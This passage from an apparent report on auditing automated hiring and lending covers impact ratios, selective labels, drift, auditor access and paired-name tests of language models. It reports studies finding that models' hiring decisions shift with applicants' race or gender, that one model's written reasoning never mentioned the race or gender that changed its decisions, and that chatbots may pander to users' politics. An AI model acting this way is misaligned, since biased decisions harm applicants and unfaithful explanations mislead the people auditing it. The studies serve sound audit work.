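Few employers have 13,000 applicants, so auditors often combine data. New York's rule lets them pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records, but the rule doesn't set a minimum share of the pooled data that must come from that employer.

Pooling reduces sampling error, but it can create a gap that exists nowhere or hide one that does. Here are two ways to arrive at the totals in the example, 100 of 200 from group A and 21 of 50 from group B:

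| Source of the records | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Case 1: office job | 40 of 100 | 18 of 45 | 1.00 |
| Case 2: first employer | 50 of 100 | 15 of 25 | 1.20 |
| Case 2: second employer | 50 of 100 | 6 of 25 | 0.48 |

In the first case, the tool selects both groups at the same rate for each job. The pooled ratio is 0.84 only because most people in group B applied for the office job, which was harder to get. In the second case, one employer selects people from group B at less than half the rate for group A, but the pooled ratio doesn't show this because it includes the other employer's results. Both employers could publish the pooled 0.84.

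The auditor can avoid both mistakes by calculating the ratio separately for each job and employer, then combining the results. She still has to think about why the groups applied for different jobs. Comparing people within each job is fair if they chose freely, but if the tool steered people from group B towards the office job, the comparison hides the effect she should be looking for.

Pooled records may also mix employers with different cut-offs. According to Gerchick and colleagues, readers of New York's audits often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling several years can also hide changes over time. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an average over the whole period would understate the gap in 2017 and overstate it in 2022.

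### Tools that give scores

For tools that only score applicants, New York's rule sets the cut-off at the median score. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides each share by the highest group's share. The auditor is in effect assuming that every employer selects the top-scoring half of applicants.

Because this measure sets the cut-off at the median, a vendor can't choose the cut-off that makes its product look best. About half the applicants score above the median, so the auditor also has more successes to count than at a strict cut-off. The measure works badly for coarse scores, though. If a tool gives marks from one to five and more than half the applicants get a five, the median is five, nobody scores above it, and every group's rate is zero.

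*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a paper by staff of the audit company Holistic AI, argues that a single cut-off can't show how groups differ across the whole range of scores. In one of its invented examples, the lower halves of two groups have the same scores, centred on 30, while the upper halves are centred on 70 in the first group and 80 in the second. Suppose each group has 100 people and the scores in each upper half have a standard deviation of 4 points. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the groups' rates is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top quarter would set its cut-off at about 75 and invite roughly 5 people from the first group and 45 from the second, a ratio of just over 0.1.

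Few real tools will produce scores like these, so Filippi and colleagues also looked at a recruitment company's data on 77,460 candidates. The company had built ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as its cut-off. The researchers checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons in all, to see whether using the median instead of the real cut-off changed the result under the four-fifths rule. It did in four. In three of these, the median measure missed a gap. For example, in one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off. In the fourth, the median measure wrongly showed a gap for Asian candidates.

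The two measures agreed in 16 of 20 comparisons for a company whose cut-off was in the middle of the scale. The median is likely to be a worse guide for an employer that interviews only the top 5%, as employers often do for competitive jobs.

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements: the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, that share was 65%. These measures would detect the gap in the invented example, but unless the auditor adjusts the weights, they count cut-offs that nobody uses as much as those employers use. An auditor who knows the real cut-off should use it, as the researchers accept. If it is unknown, a graph of the ratio at every cut-off would give a buyer more information than any single figure, though the line would become erratic at the strictest cut-offs,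 where few people pass.

### People who never reached the log

Every calculation so far includes only people who applied. If the employer's advertisements reached few people in group B, only the most determined may have applied, and they may have done well. The ratio could then be 1 or higher even though the log omits most of the people whom the employer's recruitment disadvantaged. Galdón-Clavell cites research that found women saw fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs.

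One way to find missing groups is to compare the applicants with the local labour force. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of the agency's candidates and 47.6% of the labour force. But the data contained nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the labour force. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed this, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell could not establish why older people were missing. They might not have registered, searches or employers might have excluded them, or someone might have removed them when preparing the data. The labour force is also a crude comparison for most jobs. An employer looking for nurses, for example, should compare its applicants with qualified nurses.

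### What follows from a gap

A large log from Barcelona's agency let an auditor compare outcomes for women and men by hiring stage, job type and age. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. At the shortlisting stage, however, women's ratio was 0.79 for jobs in the middle salary band, 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.77 among candidates aged 46 to 55. For the lowest-paid and part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men.

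These gaps justify an investigation, but they don't show that anyone discriminated. The data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so the auditor could not compare equally qualified men and women. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time gap, because staff chose which vacancies to match people with. But staff may have been responding to differences in experience or availability missing from the data. The gaps could also have come from TalentClue's matching, which the vendor kept secret, or from the judgment of the staff, who kept no record of their search terms or reasons.

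An investigator could at least start with the platform's filters. They let staff filter candidates by sex and age, so she could ask the agency to record which ones its staff use for full-time vacancies. She could also compare shortlists by different members of staff for similar jobs. If a requirement turned out to exclude more women, she would ask whether the job needed it.

The absence of a gap does not prove fairness either. A tool that selected people by lottery would be useless, yet its impact ratio would be about 1 for every large group. A wide confidence interval that includes 1 is even weaker evidence, because a gap the auditor failed to detect in 50 applicants may be obvious in 500.

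### Better data and its cost to privacy

Auditors can use the data they already have to publish intervals, missing-data ranges and separate results for each job. The other improvements require more personal information. If only 10 people in the example had left the form blank, the possible range for the ratio would have narrowed from 0.53–1.28 to 0.70–1.03. The employer would have had to persuade 20 more applicants to disclose their ethnicity while it was still deciding whether to reject them.

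They have reason to hesitate, since an employer that holds the data could misuse or leak them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) recommends using the data only for audits and keeping them out of the part of the system that scores people. An employer can do this by collecting the answers on a separate form that recruiters cannot access. Publishing results for small groups is also risky. If a table shows one Pacific Islander woman and a selection rate of 0%, her colleagues may be able to work out that the tool rejected her.

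In the EU, companies that use the AI Act's permission to process sensitive data must eventually delete the data. This protects applicants but makes it harder to combine several years of records for a small group. Auditors can estimate people's group from their names and addresses without asking them, as US lenders do. This fills gaps in the data, but some of the estimates will be wrong, and applicants have no say in how the auditor classifies them.

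The US federal government is dismantling some of the systems that produced these data. New York's audit takes its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large companies report their workers' race and sex to the EEOC each year. The agency voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to end that requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The form covers employees, not applicants, so employers can still ask applicants the same questions, but the city may have to write its own list of categories. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the EEOC also plans to rescind the record-keeping duties attached to the 1978 guidelines. DLA Piper's *US federal* notes that government contractors had to stop using the standard disability self-identification form by 21 September 2026. Employers that stop collecting disability information will hold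 less of their applicants' sensitive data, but will be unable to tell whether their tools reject disabled people more often.

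## Can accuracy be checked once a system is in use?

An auditor can compare selection rates using only a record of who applied and who was selected. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing how the applicants later performed as borrowers or employees, and for many of them this is never known.

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. The lender knows that 570 of the people it approved (95%) repaid, but not how many of the 400 it refused would have repaid. An auditor therefore cannot calculate what share of creditworthy applicants the lender approved. If none of the 400 would have repaid, the share is 570 / 570, or 100%. If all of them would have, it is 570 / 970, or 59%.

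Lenders and employers see outcomes only for people they approved or hired, which is known as the selective labels problem. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a lender with a million applicants and the same proportions would get the same range of possible accuracy. The missing outcomes can even hide which of two models is better. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an extreme example. In lending terms, one model predicts that everyone will repay and another that everyone will default. If outcomes are known for only a quarter of applicants, and half of those defaulted, each model is right for half of the known cases. Depending on what happens with the other three-quarters, either model could be right for up to seven-eighths of all applicants.

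Comparisons between groups are also uncertain, because the lender doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose it approved 350 of 500 men, of whom 332 repaid, and 250 of 500 women, of whom 238 repaid. It could have approved anywhere from 69% to 100% of the creditworthy men, and from 49% to 100% of the creditworthy women. The gap could be as large as 51 points in the men's favour or 31 points in the women's. A provider that follows the EU's draft standard on bias might set a tolerance of five points for this gap, but the lender's records could not show whether the system stayed within it.

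Employers usually see outcomes for a smaller share of applicants than lenders do. An employer that interviews 100 of 1,000 applicants and hires 10 sees the job performance of 1% of them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that assessments of "appropriate" accuracy under the AI Act may be wrong because of these missing outcomes. They also show that an auditor can sometimes still prove that a model is worse than it needs to be. This is possible if some alternative would be more accurate for both groups, and no less equal in its selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes were.

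Selection rates themselves escape the problem, since they don't depend on outcomes. That is a practical reason for regulators to ask for impact ratios.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice they call reject inference. In the simplest version, a lender assumes that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved ones with the same recorded characteristics. That assumption is reasonable if software made every decision from those characteristics alone, but it fails if loan officers also turned people down for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt.

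Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, compared nine ways of correcting a scorecard for Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. They could test the results properly because Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random. A scorecard built only on approved borrowers had an AUC, the measure of how well scores rank borrowers, of 0.798. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter cut this to 0.668, while the researchers' own method raised it to 0.817. Only four of the nine methods did better overall than ignoring refused applicants.

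Reject inference was more useful for checking a scorecard than for building one. When the researchers tested scorecards on approved borrowers alone, their estimates of the AUC were typically off by 0.12. They then repeatedly assigned refused applicants random provisional outcomes, based on a prior estimate of each person's risk, and the typical error fell to 0.01. However, this result comes from one lender with fully automated approvals, where the method's basic assumption is unusually likely to hold.

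Where people's judgment influenced approvals, a lender could in theory correct for their unrecorded reasons. To do so, the lender would need a characteristic that helps predict repayment but had no influence of its own on approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger case, and found no such characteristic in either. Most lenders would face the same problem, because a lender trying to avoid defaults will already have used any characteristic that predicts repayment.

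Some checks are circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) tested a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia on 264 refused applicants and took the model's rating of them as risky as validation. None of them had received a loan, so the test could show only that the model agreed with the earlier refusals.

It is more honest to report a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) reports one for personal loans at a large Australian bank. If applicants without loans would have defaulted as often as similar borrowers, the AUC of the paper's test score was 0.637. If they could have been up to 1.5 times as likely to default, it was between 0.575 and 0.705. The score's average squared error was 24% larger for funded applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. To argue that no such gap existed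 among all applicants, the bank would have to claim that people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. An auditor can ask the bank's staff whether they believe that, which is easier than asking them to defend a statistical method.

### Outcomes from other lenders and other decision-makers

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record whether they repay. Suppose 150 of the 400 refused applicants in the example got a similar loan from another lender, and 120 of them repaid. If all 150 would have done the same with the first lender's loan, then the first lender approved between 61% and 83% of its creditworthy applicants, whatever is true of the other 250. To get a single figure, the auditor has to assume that the 250 resemble the 150. They probably don't, because the second lender also chose whom to approve. The two lenders'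 terms may also differ, and someone who defaults at 40% interest might have repaid at 10%.

A cheaper substitute is to label refused applicants good or bad according to their bureau scores, without any record of a later loan, but this only replaces one score with another. When Kozodoi and colleagues tried it, it did slightly worse than ignoring refused applicants, with an AUC of 0.7978 against 0.7984.

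Comparing strict and lenient staff can also help estimate how often borderline applicants default. Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 applicants at random. The strict officer approves 50, of whom 2 default, and the lenient one approves 70, of whom 8 default. Because the two groups of applicants are alike, the 20 extra approvals account for the 6 extra defaults, so about 30% of borderline applicants default. This estimate holds only if the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely when the comparison relies on randomly assigned decision-makers, who may disagree about what matters as well as how strict to be.

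*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) used this method to study a high-cost British lender that assigned new applicants to loan examiners by blind rotation. Borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in long-run profit than borderline applicants born in the UK, nearly four times as much. The examiners had therefore held immigrants to a higher standard.

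*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied hiring at a large US company that randomly assigned CVs to screeners. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better afterwards than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not acting on useful information missing from the records. That made it safer to estimate how applicants who were never interviewed would have done from the results of similar applicants who were. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the applicants whom a conventional screening model picked for interview, compared with 10% of those its recruiters picked. But the model would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants from 9.4% to 4.2%.

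This method can't be used as companies automate, because software that applies one cut-off to everyone has no strict and lenient versions to compare, unless the company changes the cut-off while its applicants stay the same.

### Approving some applicants at random

The most reliable remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the system would refuse. The sample must be large enough and really random, but the method needs no assumptions about who these people are. If the lender in the example approved 40 of the 400 and 28 repaid, it could estimate that about 280 of the 400 were creditworthy. It could then estimate that the system had approved about 67% of all creditworthy applicants, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 72%. The lender would have to absorb the losses on the 12 loans that defaulted.

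At Monedo, 39% of normally approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of those approved at random from all applicants. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents the same period, these figures imply that Monedo approved between 36% and 72% of its creditworthy applicants. The range is wide mainly because the exact acceptance rate is unknown, though Monedo could look it up.

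Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested how many refused applicants a lender needs to approve to see how badly its model has been harmed by learning only from its own approvals. In experiments on three real datasets, approving 2–5% was enough, at almost no cost. The quality of the refusals improved only when the lender approved some of these applicants, but ordinary accuracy was highest when it approved none, so a lender guided by accuracy would never run the experiment.

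A lender can learn more from the same number of loans by approving applicants whose outcomes would be most informative. Mansouri tested this by hiding some known loan outcomes and then revealing about 16% of them. Revealing the outcomes that mattered most for the estimate removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, while revealing outcomes at random removed 16%. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea for interviews, with a model that favoured applicants whose prospects were most uncertain. Of the applicants it chose, an estimated 27% would have been hired and 24.3% were Black or Hispanic.

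Random approval harms some borrowers in ways these figures omit. Two in three of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers got into serious arrears, and a default can damage someone's credit record for years. A lender could limit the harm by keeping the experimental loans small. Random interviews are much less risky for applicants, but they only show who does well in interviews. An employer would have to hire people at random to find out who does well at the job.

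### Is the recorded outcome the right one?

Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead if the company recorded the wrong thing. Monedo defined default as falling behind for three consecutive months, while Rambachan and colleagues looked at default within five months. The choice of measure can determine whether an audit finds bias. The British lender judged its examiners on short-run default, and on that measure Dobbie and colleagues found no bias against immigrant or older applicants. They found bias only when they measured long-run profit, because these borrowers were more likely to miss early payments and then turn out to be good customers. Long-run profit isn't a neutral standard either, since a high-cost lender may profit most from people who keep having to borrow.

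Hiring outcomes are more subjective. Li and colleagues measured success mainly by whether the company hired someone, which is another decision by the same company. They had performance ratings for only a small subset of the people hired, and they cite research in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential. A tool that predicts such ratings will look accurate when tested against them, even where it underrates women. Retention can be measured without a manager's judgment, but people also leave because of harassment or a better offer.

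Biased hiring can lead an algorithm to favour the group that was discriminated against. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) models a manager prejudiced against Black applicants, who in effect demands more of them and so hires fewer. Those hired are unusually good, so an algorithm trained on their records predicts higher productivity for Black applicants. This result requires a fair measure of productivity. If the same manager also writes the ratings, the prejudice may push the algorithm the other way, and an auditor can't tell from the ratings alone which effect is larger.

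### When the applicants change

Applicants, conditions or the model can change over time in ways that make earlier test results unreliable. This is called drift. For example, a lender might start advertising to students, or a recession might push reliable borrowers into default. Once applicants write their CVs with chatbots, a polished CV becomes a weaker sign of ability.

Lenders commonly use the population stability index to watch for changes in their applicants. It compares the current share of applicants in each score band with the earlier share. For each band, lenders multiply the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then add up the results. Suppose the shares of applicants with low, middle and high scores were 30%, 40% and 30%, and are now 45%, 40% and 15%. The index is 0.15 × ln(1.5) + 0 + (−0.15) × ln(0.5) = 0.165. *Forecasting Out-of-Time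 Credit Scoring Model Risk* (Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of thumb in which a value below 0.1 means a stable population and one above 0.25 means a significant change.

The index can trigger an alarm when the model still works, for example if more high-risk people apply and the model correctly gives them low scores. It can also stay at zero while the model fails, if the same kinds of people start to default more often. Yoshida and colleagues, writing for Brazil's central bank, point out that the index can't guarantee predictions are still as closely related to defaults as before.

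Some measures of accuracy also deteriorate faster than others. *CredWise* (2026) tested a model built on loans from 2007 to 2016. Its AUC was 0.709 for 2017 and 0.711 for 2018, so it ranked borrowers about equally well in both years. But of the people it flagged as likely to default, 35% did so in 2017 and only 26% in 2018. The other published figures imply that the overall default rate fell from about 23% to 16%, which would explain most of the change. A validator who tracked only the AUC would have missed that a larger share of the flags were wrong in 2018.

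### When the model changes the outcome

A low score can help to cause the default it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a rule under which several credit inquiries within 14 days count as one. People whose inquiries fall just outside that period score five points lower on average, although their credit reports are the same. Among people with earlier negative entries on their records, an extra counted inquiry raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years. For this group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling. Back-testing would count those defaults as successful predictions. Duarte and Fonseca show that measures of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers, such as the AUC, reward the score for the defaults it causes.

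Retraining can make the records steadily less representative. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly rebuilt its scorecard from the applicants it had approved. The scorecard seemed to let in about 1% of bad borrowers when it was judged on those applicants, but 21% of the new applicants it would have accepted were bad borrowers.

### When the tool changes without notice

An employer that uses a vendor's screening tool over the internet may not know that the vendor has replaced the model. If the tool relies on another company's language model, the vendor may not have chosen the change. The same CV could score 72 on Monday and 64 on Tuesday, with no explanation on the recruiter's screen.

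An employer can detect a change in the vendor's model without waiting for outcomes. It can store a few hundred past applications, resubmit them every week and compare the scores. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the employer should first run the set several times to learn how much the scores normally vary. If 10 of 500 applicants usually move from one side of the cut-off to the other between runs and one week 60 do, something has changed. The employer still has to find out whether the new version is better or worse, and for whom. A contract can help by requiring the vendor to record the version behind each score and announce updates in advance.

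### What monitoring can detect, and when

The AI Act will require providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but much of what they most need to know arrives late.

| What a company can compare | When it can know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a fixed set of stored applications | At once | Changes in the applicants |
| Applicants' characteristics, scores and selection rates by group | Within days or weeks | Changes in how those characteristics relate to repayment or job performance |
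| First missed payments, early reviews at work | After a few months | People who start badly and then do well |
| Defaults, longer-term job performance | After a year or more | Everyone refused or not hired |

A company that relies on the early measures in the third row to save time may miss bias, as happened at the British lender, where short-run default concealed the examiners' bias. Early arrears are useful as an early warning, but an auditor should check later whether they meant the same thing for each group.

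### How long does an annual audit stay informative?

Suppose an auditor examines a lender in January 2029 and counts defaults within 12 months. The latest full year of loans she can use is 2027, because many 2028 borrowers have not yet had 12 months to default. If the next audit is in January 2030, her report will by then describe lending decisions that are two to three years old.

Good results on old data are a weak guide to which model will do best later. Yoshida and colleagues compared models built on one bank's loans with models built on loans from the whole Brazilian financial system. In 48 comparisons of predictions 12 months ahead, the model that fitted the original data better also did better a year later in 26 (54%), hardly more often than chance. A method based on simulated defaults among the new borrowers picked the better model in 34 of the 48.

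No fixed period of validity suits audits of every system. The ranking from an unchanged bank scorecard may stay accurate for years, as it did in *CredWise*, while the predicted default rates need correcting within one. An audit of a hiring tool can be out of date within weeks if the vendor installs a new version or the employer raises the cut-off. It would make more sense for an audit to expire when the model, the cut-off or the mix of applicants changes materially, or after a year at most. The report would then need to state which version the auditor tested, at what cut-off and on whose applications, so that a buyer can compare these with the tool now in use.

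## What access does an auditor need, and what can invented applicants reveal?

A log of past decisions shows what happened to each applicant, but not what would have happened to the same person under a different name. To find out, an auditor needs the company's permission to run the tool again on an altered application.

### Six levels of access

| What the auditor gets | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
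|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The company reported an impact ratio of 0.84 | The figure includes everyone it should |
| Decision logs | The tool selected one group less often than another | The tool would have scored the same person differently under another name |
| Ability to submit test cases | Changing the name changes this version's scores | A particular number of real applicants lost interviews because of it |
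| Documents and staff | The developers tested for bias and gave reasons for their choices | The finished tool behaves as the documents describe |
| Training data | The data include few older applicants | The finished model underrates older applicants |
| The model's internals | The model encodes applicants' race, and removing that information changes its decisions | Recruiters use the scores fairly |

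An auditor with the access in the table's bottom row doesn't automatically have the information in the rows above it. If she has a full copy of the model but no logs, she can't tell who applied or what happened to them. EU authorities can legally demand most of this material, but a hired auditor gets what the contract provides.

Training data and design documents are poor substitutes for the finished model, because developers can build quite different models from the same data, as Cen and Alur point out. Documents can still expose a problem that nobody thought to test for. Around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted posts that made people angry. An auditor who had read the formula could have questioned that choice before the company noticed the harm in 2019.

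### Are test cases enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. An auditor with only that access will miss failures that her inputs don't trigger. She can't examine the parts of a system separately, and if she asks a language model to explain its answer, the explanation may not match how the model reached that answer.

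Their example of what access to a model's internals adds is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor could submit thousands of questions without finding any pandering, but this wouldn't rule it out. If she also showed that nobody could tell a conservative user from a liberal one by examining the model's internal signals, she would have much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander.

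Later the same year, Cen and Alur treated test queries as the minimum access an auditor needs. Queries provide evidence about the specific model that applicants will face, reveal little about how it works, and remain usable when the company changes its design. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to. But they go too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, because that holds only if the employer runs the version that was tested, with the same instructions.

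Companies often object that deeper access would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers without copying the model, or having them work on site under confidentiality agreements, as inspectors and financial auditors do in other industries.

### How a paired test works

The auditor makes two copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name, one that people associate with white applicants and one with Black applicants. She submits each copy separately, records the decisions, and repeats this with other CVs, names and vacancies. Pairs in which both copies get the same answer don't affect the gap in success rates between the two sets of names. If names make no difference, the remaining pairs should favor each set about equally often.

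Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 language models. The oldest, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, and a split that uneven would almost never occur by chance.

Social scientists developed the method to test human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) recounts an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Paired tests are much easier with software, because an auditor can submit thousands of applications without wasting a recruiter's time or waiting years for enough real applicants. But extra pairs only reduce the role of chance, and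 they don't make up for unrealistic CVs.

New York's rule allows invented applicants only when there are too few real ones for a statistically significant audit. Cen and Alur point out that the rule gives no guidance on how to create them, although different methods could produce very different results.

### What studies of language models have found

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They created eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns and replacing the applicant's college with one picked at random from three. Eight language models then rated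 each version from 1 to 5.

The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interviews, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. Ordinary impact ratios for the original applications were harder to interpret. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants at the strictest cut-off and worse at the next one. Differences in qualifications could have explained either of those results, but not the results of the paired test.

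These models are now old, and their results don't carry over reliably even to other versions of the same product. Gaebler and colleagues found that a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants, while the 2023 version that Gao and colleagues tested favoured white people and men. The tasks differed too, since Gaebler and colleagues had the model rate teachers and Gao and colleagues had it make yes-or-no decisions on entry-level jobs. Gao and colleagues found that every model they tested from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. They see this as a reversal between generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023, which is thin evidence for a trend. They also point out that a gap in either direction is a failure of equal treatment.

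### When realistic details change the result

A vendor might try to prevent bias by instructing the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such instructions worked well in simple tests. But gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men, when the tests included details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. If a model invited 50% of the favoured group and 38% of the other, the impact ratio would be 0.76.

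The gaps were hard to predict. Three commercial models developed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when the researchers added Meta's company description. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but one returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an employer that keeps these explanations to show fair treatment has very weak evidence.

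Access to the models' internals was more useful. In four open models, the researchers found the signals that distinguish Black from white applicants and men from women, then set those signals to a neutral midpoint for everyone. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, while scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, since nobody could have made or checked this repair through test queries alone.

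### When the test creates the result

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and white applicants differed by about 0.2 points.

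The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Those listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, so an auditor who always put the white applicant first might mistake an effect of order for racial bias. The study is reassuring about simple decisions, but it used short instructions and only 12 basic profiles in each field. It doesn't show how these models would respond to company details like those Karvonen and Marks added.

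*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports a more dramatic false alarm. Nine open models were asked to choose the better of two CVs that differed only in a section on activities and interests. When the models had to pick one, their choices implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time. When they scored each CV separately out of 100, the groups' scores differed by less than 0.13 points. An auditor who reported only the forced choices would have concluded that the models discriminated severely.

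An audit's result also depends on what the model is asked, since a model could shortlist women more often and still suggest paying them less. Keita and colleagues created male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, each in two recruiter roles, to estimate a salary. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of this gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but for only one of four in the senior expert role.

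The auditor needs to test the output that recruiters will see, using the employer's own instructions and more than one format. The employer can't substitute a study of the model inside its tool for this test.

### What does a name stand for?

Besides race and sex, a name can suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that make decisions about people, found that two language models judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for Black and white names. If a tool marks down an applicant named "José Hernández", the auditor can't tell from the name alone whether the tool responded to his ethnicity or to a guess about his nationality.

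Different signals of the same identity can give different results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked models for health, salary and legal advice and indicated the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Responses to Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but responses to the same group had a correlation of only 0.66 across different types of signal. The direction of the racial gap sometimes depended on the signal. These were advice tasks, but they suggest that an auditor who finds no effect of names in a hiring tool should still try other signals, such as memberships or dialect in an interview transcript.

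Some characteristics are hard to vary on their own. An auditor can make an applicant older by moving the graduation date back twenty years, but then she has to add twenty years of work or leave a gap, and either could legitimately affect the score.

### Bias in the rest of the CV

If a vendor deletes every name before its tool scores the CVs, the tool will pass any test that changes only names, even if it penalises career breaks, which are more common among women. Gaebler and colleagues warn that their method is usually conservative for this reason. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the Texas applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender fairly well from what remained.

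Language models can pick up similar clues. In Chen and Xiao's tests, models identified the applicant's ethnic background from activities and interests about 76% of the time when every CV listed the same language. Even a single word can be a clue. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined anonymised German CVs written by AI and found that "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, was consistently associated with the women's CVs.

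*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes how language models favour text that resembles their own output, which would help applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer uses. A paired test that changes only names would not detect this advantage, because both copies have the same style.

Auditors can look for such effects by letting qualifications differ between groups as they do in the population. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) built 60,884 CVs from US statistics on education, work experience, names and places of residence. It estimated how much of each gap in scores came through education and experience and how much through names and addresses. In 6 of 120 tests, the overall gap was close to zero because two effects of race or gender worked in opposite directions, so an audit of selection rates would have missed both. Someone must still decide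 which differences are legitimate. A gap from years of experience is easier to defend than one from an address, but only if the job needs that much experience.

### Checking one decision at a time

Most paired tests measure an average, which is little help to an applicant who wants to understand her own rejection. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes re-scoring each real applicant as if she belonged to the favoured group. If the decision changes, the system flags it for a person to review. In one example, an applicant scored 28 and was rejected, but would have scored 66 and advanced if her recorded sex, race and age group had been different.

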